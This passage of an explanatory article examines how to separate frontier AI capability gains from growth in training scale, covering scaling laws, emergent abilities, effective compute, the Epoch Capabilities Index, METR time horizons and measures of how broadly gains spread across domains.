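# Telling broad capability gains in frontier AI models apart from growth in scale

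## Scale and what it predicts about capability

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all of them are large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers release new ones several times a year, and a new model often improves on the last in mathematics, programming, science and computer security at once. Part of the improvement comes from scale, as developers use more computation for training, larger networks and more data, and part comes from better methods. Telling these apart is hard because developers tend to change both in the same release and seldom publish the figures.

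Suppose a new model beats its predecessor in mathematics, software engineering, biology, law and cybersecurity. One way to judge whether this is only "a bigger model" is to ask whether someone who knew how much more computation went into training could have forecast the gains. Such forecasts work well for the model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for scores on particular tests.

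### What goes into a model, and how researchers test it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checked answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Researchers often report scores as if they were abilities, which Kearns (2025) criticises in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A score can differ from ability because the questions may have appeared in the training data, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can change the result.

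A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its network, and the largest models have many billions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network in short pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each next token a little better. An important part of post-training, which follows, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded kinds of answer more likely.

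Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model also uses compute each time it answers, and it uses far more if it writes out a long chain of reasoning first. This extra reasoning can raise a score without any change in training compute, so a comparison between two models can mislead if one was allowed to reason for longer.

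### The scaling law for loss

Scale is best at predicting loss, which measures a model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a passage, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%.

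Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because human text is not completely predictable. The N term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training data. A training run takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed compute budget, training a larger model means using fewer tokens.

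In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the formula with its published constants fitted them badly, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had printed rounded values and partly because their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. We can use these constants to compare DeepMind's Gopher with the smaller Chinchilla, the comparison that made the formula famous.

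| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical: ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.89 |

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but a worse loss. Its penalty for limited data is 0.13 and its penalty for limited size only 0.05, while Chinchilla's two penalties are about 0.08 each, so Gopher's developers had used too much of their compute on size and too little on data. Benchmark results were consistent with the formula. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks on what Hoffmann and colleagues treat as the same compute budget, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points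 above Gopher.

"A bigger model" is ambiguous, since a model can have more parameters without using more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run.

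### From loss to a task score

The hypothetical model in the table uses a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, and the loss falls from 1.97 to 1.89. The typical probability given to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 15%. These figures are only illustrative, because all three models lie outside the range of the runs used for the fit, the hypothetical one very far outside. Nobody can tell from such a change in loss whether the model will now solve a competition problem or find a flaw in a web server. Researchers have to estimate how loss relates to score separately for each task.

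Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models, at four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and with four amounts of data for each size. They used these to predict how two much larger models would score, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training all the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the large ones.

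They first fitted the formula above to "task loss", the model's prediction error on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions rather than on text in general. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy. An S shape fits because a weak model guesses at random, a strong one approaches 100%, and accuracy changes quickly only in between. Combining the two steps gives a forecast of accuracy from N and D alone.

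The forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores for both large models on four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. It rose above 30 points when Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, without the intermediate loss. The forecasts were most clearly wrong on two sets of school science questions, where the large models did better than predicted. Errors were generally larger on benchmarks whose scores fluctuated from one saved version of a small model to the next.

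These results come from favourable conditions. The small and large models shared one architecture and data mixture, and Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks as too noisy. They also chose a question format that counts the most probable continuation among the options as the model's answer. They note that when models must instead answer with a letter from a list of options, the ability appears only at several billion parameters, so small models would have given them nothing to extrapolate from.

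Without that selection, downstream accuracy is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and sorted them by how accuracy changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, accuracy fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, showed no trend, fluctuated, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

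Small changes in set-up could also alter the pattern. On one test of commonsense questions, accuracy rose and fell in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues also compared two bodies of training text, and which one appeared better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or computer code. One of their examples is weaker evidence against a predictable trend than it looks, because a test that seemed to have no trend showed one once they included models with a wider range of losses.

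Given the result from Lourie and colleagues, a forecaster has to show that a particular task scales smoothly before relying on it. The result does not show that task scores are unpredictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues say that better technique might overcome the problem, and they worked with research models far smaller than those at the frontier.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work in which pretraining loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, architecture and tokenization, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Someone comparing two frontier models can rarely assume that the data is the same. If the developer of the five-domain model added many mathematical proofs and a lot of program code, the gains in those domains could exceed what the loss on ordinary text would suggest.

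### Emergent abilities and the reply to them

Since 2022, researchers have studied tasks on which accuracy stays flat as models grow and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, one cannot predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, because their results show no trend. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, models at about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better.

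Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the design of the network and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the redesign, which suggests the developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from the flat results at smaller scales.

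*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these leaps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A metric that gives full marks for a perfect answer and none for a near miss can make steady improvement look sudden. Addition is the standard example. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, the ability seems to appear all at once. According to Quanta Magazine, when the researchers measured how much of the digit sequence was correct, performance improved gradually as models grew.

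If a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and any wrong step ruins the result, the chance of completing the task correctly is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

On a task with ten independent steps, raising a model's success rate per step from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes its benchmark score, while a smaller improvement, from 0.80 to 0.95, raises the score from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the scores would report stagnation followed by a breakthrough. Real tasks don't fit this calculation exactly, because a model can recover from a bad step if it detects the mistake, and because errors tend to cluster on hard problems. Still, a large jump by the five-domain model on a benchmark of long tasks may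 reflect fairly ordinary progress on each step.

The leap still matters to somebody who needs the whole task done, because their tool has gone from nearly always failing to working more often than not, whichever metric is used. The argument removes only the leap's unpredictability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets Schaeffer and colleagues this way. On its reading, they do not forbid all-or-nothing scoring, but if people call an ability emergent because they could not predict it, and a continuous metric makes it more predictable, then the emergence was a mirage.

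Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring issue themselves. They measured loss on the correct answers for six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models that still scored close to chance. They considered scoring at best a partial explanation, because scores also rose suddenly on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

Later experiments partly support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. The researchers used one all-or-nothing measure, accuracy, and two continuous ones, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss had fallen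 below a certain level, and then improved. If that holds generally, a smooth fall in loss can still bring abilities that nobody could have predicted from the scores of weaker models, even on continuous measures.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small models at the moment an ability appeared. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting values. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then jumped. The timing of the jump varied between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

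The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, the settings that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the later patterns for 16 attention heads, the components that hold them, into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared at once. This is strong evidence of a real internal change, because the jump showed up in probability, which is a continuous measure, and the intervention was causal. However, the models were tiny and the tasks very simple, mostly with one test item each. A broad benchmark averages over many skills, so its score could still rise smoothly even if each skill appeared suddenly at its own random time.

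All-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the leaps reported in 2022, but not all of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly concludes from the later work that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it.

### Effective compute, and why raw compute stopped tracking capability

The discussion so far has assumed that training methods stay roughly constant, but they improve. Researchers try to account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods relative to a reference year. If 2025 methods needed only a tenth of the compute that 2023 methods needed for the same result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms.

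*How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much raw pretraining compute as either of two smaller Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The smaller models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which perhaps doubles their effective compute, but they may also have trained for longer than was optimal, which would reduce it. After both adjustments, the estimated ratio is 70 to 140.

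Effective compute is useful for describing progress but can mislead when used to explain it, because researchers infer efficiency from results. They measure how well a model performs and estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match it. If the five-domain model does better than its raw compute suggests, one can always attribute the difference to efficiency and conclude that effective compute rose as much as capability did. That conclusion is true by construction, so testing whether a gain is only scale requires either raw training compute or an efficiency estimate that comes from other models.

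For a long time the distinction hardly mattered in practice. OpenAI's successive GPT models each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before and were each clearly better. GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an analysis by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, by the reckoning in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

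Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until around September 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Researchers then worked out how to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining, and it cost very little because spending on post-training was still so small. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques allow about a tenfold cut in pretraining compute for the same performance, though it calls this figure rough and dependent on the benchmark. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without them.

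Epoch AI had to estimate these figures because OpenAI had not published them. It also counted only the final training run, while OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, was probably rising, with projections of about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The boundary of a training run is also unclear. If a large model generates training data for a small one, analysts must choose whether to count the large model's compute towards the small one's total. Epoch AI did not expect the break to last, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total budget. It forecast that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

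The largest training runs were not producing the best models, and GPT-5 was only one example. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year.

An October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 30 countries, reached a similar view. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about the update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl list that year's gains: from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from over 100 fields; from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, which has research-level mathematics problems; and from 75% to 85% on graduate-level science questions. They write that the gains came "largely without the need for larger training runs". The gains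 still took more compute of another kind, since reasoning models use more of it on each answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also acknowledge that the three figures are strongest as evidence for subjects in which answers are easy to check. Even so, performance improved in several domains at once while the size of training runs, the usual measure of scale, barely changed.

Scale is what a developer puts into a model, and it can be stated before anyone tests the result. The size of a gain (how far measured capability rises) and its breadth (how many domains share in the rise, and how evenly) are outputs, which researchers can establish only by testing the finished model. Kearns builds this separation into a statistical model in which scale influences capabilities, and capabilities influence benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On a large public collection of results, it predicted scores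 on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that did not separate scale from capability. Laws that set thresholds in FLOP regulate the input. Measuring the output requires a separate metric, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

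## Measuring how large a gain is

A percentage point on a benchmark represents different amounts of capability at different scores, because accuracy follows an S-shaped curve and hardly moves at either end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's first two language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Models now pass through the steep middle of the curve quickly.

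The curve also starts and ends at different scores on different tests. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in an answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. Averaging many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because the average moves mostly with whichever tests are in their responsive range that year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and tests on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both rest on one formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

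$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. Ho and colleagues compare the idea to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

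Here are the scores the formula gives for three models on three tests, each with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Test of difficulty 130 | Test of difficulty 150 | Test of difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 155 | 99.3% | 73% | 4.7% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

Each row adds 5 points of capability. The step from 150 to 155 raises the score by 23 percentage points on the middle test and by about 1 on the easy one. Someone who followed only the middle test would think that progress then slowed, because the next step adds only 15 percentage points. Someone who followed only the hard test would think it was speeding up. Yet each step multiplies the odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by about 2.7 on every test in the table.

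Ho and colleagues estimate capability, difficulty and slope, which can't be observed directly, from a table of published scores with many gaps. A program searches for the values that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to all the scores at once. Tests that several models have taken make it possible to put the estimates on a common scale.

Suppose again that every slope is 0.2. Model A scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a medium one, so its capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 below the medium test's. Model B comes out two years later, when people no longer use the easy test. It scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one, so its capability is 5 points above the medium test's difficulty and 5 below the hard test's. B is therefore 15 points more capable than A, and the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one, although no model took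 both. The formula also predicts that A would score about 1.8% on the hard test.

The real table had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The public index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the units of the capability scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A model at 160 is therefore ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance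 between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is not "7% better" than GPT-5. Older models' values can shift slightly when new results come in, because the program estimates all the values together.

Rating each model with a single number means assuming that one general factor lies behind its scores in every domain. This simplification predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images.

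The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding any questions. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the least certain part, because most models still score near zero on them. Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

### The frontier trend and the change of rate in 2024

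Ho and colleagues measured the pace of progress using only models that were the most capable when they came out. This frontier rose by about 0.55 a year in the paper's units (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a rate of about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. A new model that scores 7 points above the frontier of six months earlier is therefore on trend.

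To look for a change in rate, researchers fit two straight lines that meet at a date, estimate that date as part of the fit, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. On the historical data, the estimated date was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of about 1.95.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial histories in which they knew whether the pace had changed. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. In histories with no speed-up, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, a positive result would be only about 2.6 times as likely when there was a speed-up as when there wasn't. They therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation,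 not as proof.

Other evidence supports the 2024 result. A straight-line projection from the frontier in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's models, all of which used the long reasoning that developers had just learned to train. Epoch AI later checked several measures for changes in the rate of progress and found a speed-up on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without outside tools, but that test had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a real change. Still, the acceleration is better established for tasks with easily checked answers than for capability in general.

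Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a more recent speed-up, of 1.9 times since October 2025, on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. The article is about an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses more familiar units. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A model with a three-hour horizon may itself finish a three-hour task in minutes.

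Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR assembled 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, each with a program that marks the result. It typically had about four engineers attempt each task against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there was no valid measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tried the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to its chance p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

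$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

This is nearly the ECI formula, but it uses human time instead of a difficulty inferred from scores. The chance of success is 50% when α = β log₂ t, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates for a series of models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimates at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%.

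METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

The ECI and the time horizon agree closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between them on about 60% of the models that had both measurements, and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The conversion gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which match METR's findings. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling roughly every four months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures rely on tasks that a program can mark, and developers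 train their models heavily on such tasks.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, accounted for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as individual testers differ, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting the testers' failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

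A constant error of this kind does not change the doubling time, because it multiplies early and late horizons by the same factor, but an error that grew with task length would change it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether this happened.

### Whether a point means the same everywhere

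Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but measuring how much better requires an assumption about the scale. Suppose a student's chance of beating you in a mathematics test goes from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The logistic curve treats these as two equal steps, but that doesn't mean the student's ability grew by the same amount each time. Similarly, if we stretched the upper part of the ECI scale and adjusted the curves to match, the new version would predict every score equally well, but the steady rise of 15 points a year would look like an acceleration. Critics conclude that charts of AI progress have no good y-axis.

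Some conclusions hold despite this argument. Stretching the scale does not change the ranking of models. A smooth stretch also preserves an abrupt change of pace, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. It may not preserve a gradual acceleration, and even an abrupt one could be an artefact if the scale is uneven at the level frontier models had reached by then.

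Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's time-horizon results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

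This unevenness probably doesn't explain the acceleration, and may even make it look smaller than it was. On the rounded figures in Lee's list, the frontier took 21 months to go from 4 to 40 minutes, doubling about every six months, mostly over the range where doublings were easier. It then took eight months to go from 40 minutes to 3 hours, doubling in less than four months even though each doubling was harder.

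In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another common measure, the perplexity of a model before post-training, which is the pretraining loss in a different form. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but noted that perplexity depends on the data and on how a developer splits text into tokens, so it is hard to compare between companies. The measure also leaves out the effects of post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar values in OpenAI's chart, although their capabilities are very different.

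### Saturation and METR's November 2026 update

A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. The ECI can recover from saturation when someone adds a harder benchmark that enough models have taken. METR's original time horizons depended on one set of tasks, and to find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Its time horizon estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, Lee reports, so nobody could tell whether its apparent lead over the trend was real.

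With few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running results, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore doesn't show whether a model is on the trend or far above it.

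METR responded to this problem in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR assessed public models on abilities that matter for AI research, using its own index, the MCI, as well as time horizons. It also carried out robustness checks and published diagnostics for the time horizon. An index that isn't tied to human time can combine many different tests, though its units are harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note of the ECI.

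METR's update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the exponential trend on checkable tasks, but they are good reason not to read a long time horizon as the ability to do any job of that length.

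In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin had already objected that METR's tasks were unrealistic and its group of human testers small and unrepresentative. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes, for instance, and none require working with other agents. AI companies' internal records give some idea of how much this matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons inferred from capability indexes were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

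An 80% threshold makes the real horizons look especially short. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated a 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so a 50% horizon would be around two hours rather than 16 minutes. The same data show clear progress since March, with the success rate rising from 23% to 46% on these tasks and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are almost identical in percentage points, but the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones.

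## Measuring how many domains a gain covers

The ECI gives each model a single number, so it can't show whether a gain came from every domain or only one. The following example compares four possible successors to a model that scores 50 in each of five domains.

| Gain in each domain | Average gain | Smallest gain | Domains that gain | Effective number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
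| 25, 25, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 46, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 |

The average is the same in every row. The last column is an illustration, not an established measure of AI progress. It divides the square of the total gain by the sum of the squared gains, where g is the gain in each domain:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

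For the second row this is 50² / (25² + 25²) = 2. Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament. A plain count of improved domains isn't enough. In the bottom row, all five domains improve, but 46 of the 50 points are in one of them.

The effective number doesn't measure the size of the gains. A gain of one point in each domain also gives 5, so the number is only useful alongside the average gain. It also fails when a domain gets worse, since a rise of 10 in one domain and a fall of 10 in another give an effective number of zero. The smallest gain is more useful in that case, because a negative value shows the loss.

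These columns describe the breadth of a gain, whereas most published measures describe the breadth of a model at one moment. If a model scores 80 in mathematics and 20 in law and then gains 10 points in both, its gain is even, but its scores are as uneven as before. Published measures also define breadth differently. Some count the domains in which a model reaches a set level, some measure how evenly it performs, and others measure how reliably it does well over a wide range of tasks.

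### Domains above a set level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on which percentile of human performance a system reaches and whether it is narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the split between narrow and general with five levels of generality. Both schemes correctly class a chess program as narrow, however well it plays.

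Counting the domains in which a model scores above any fixed threshold overstates small gains that cross the threshold and misses large gains that end just below it. If the threshold is 80, a model that goes from 79 to 81 in five domains adds five domains to its count, while one that goes from 20 to 78 in all five adds none.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give partial credit instead of using a pass/fail bar. They took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult.

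| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
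| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

Scores rose in seven of the ten domains, and the effective number of domains is 5.7, so the gain was broad by either count. But a third of the gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because, in this assessment, it could not process images or sound. Adding a new kind of input makes a gain broader but doesn't show that the model got better at what it could already do.

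Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for storing memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the average so that strength in one domain cannot fully make up for failure in another. The method uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

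$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

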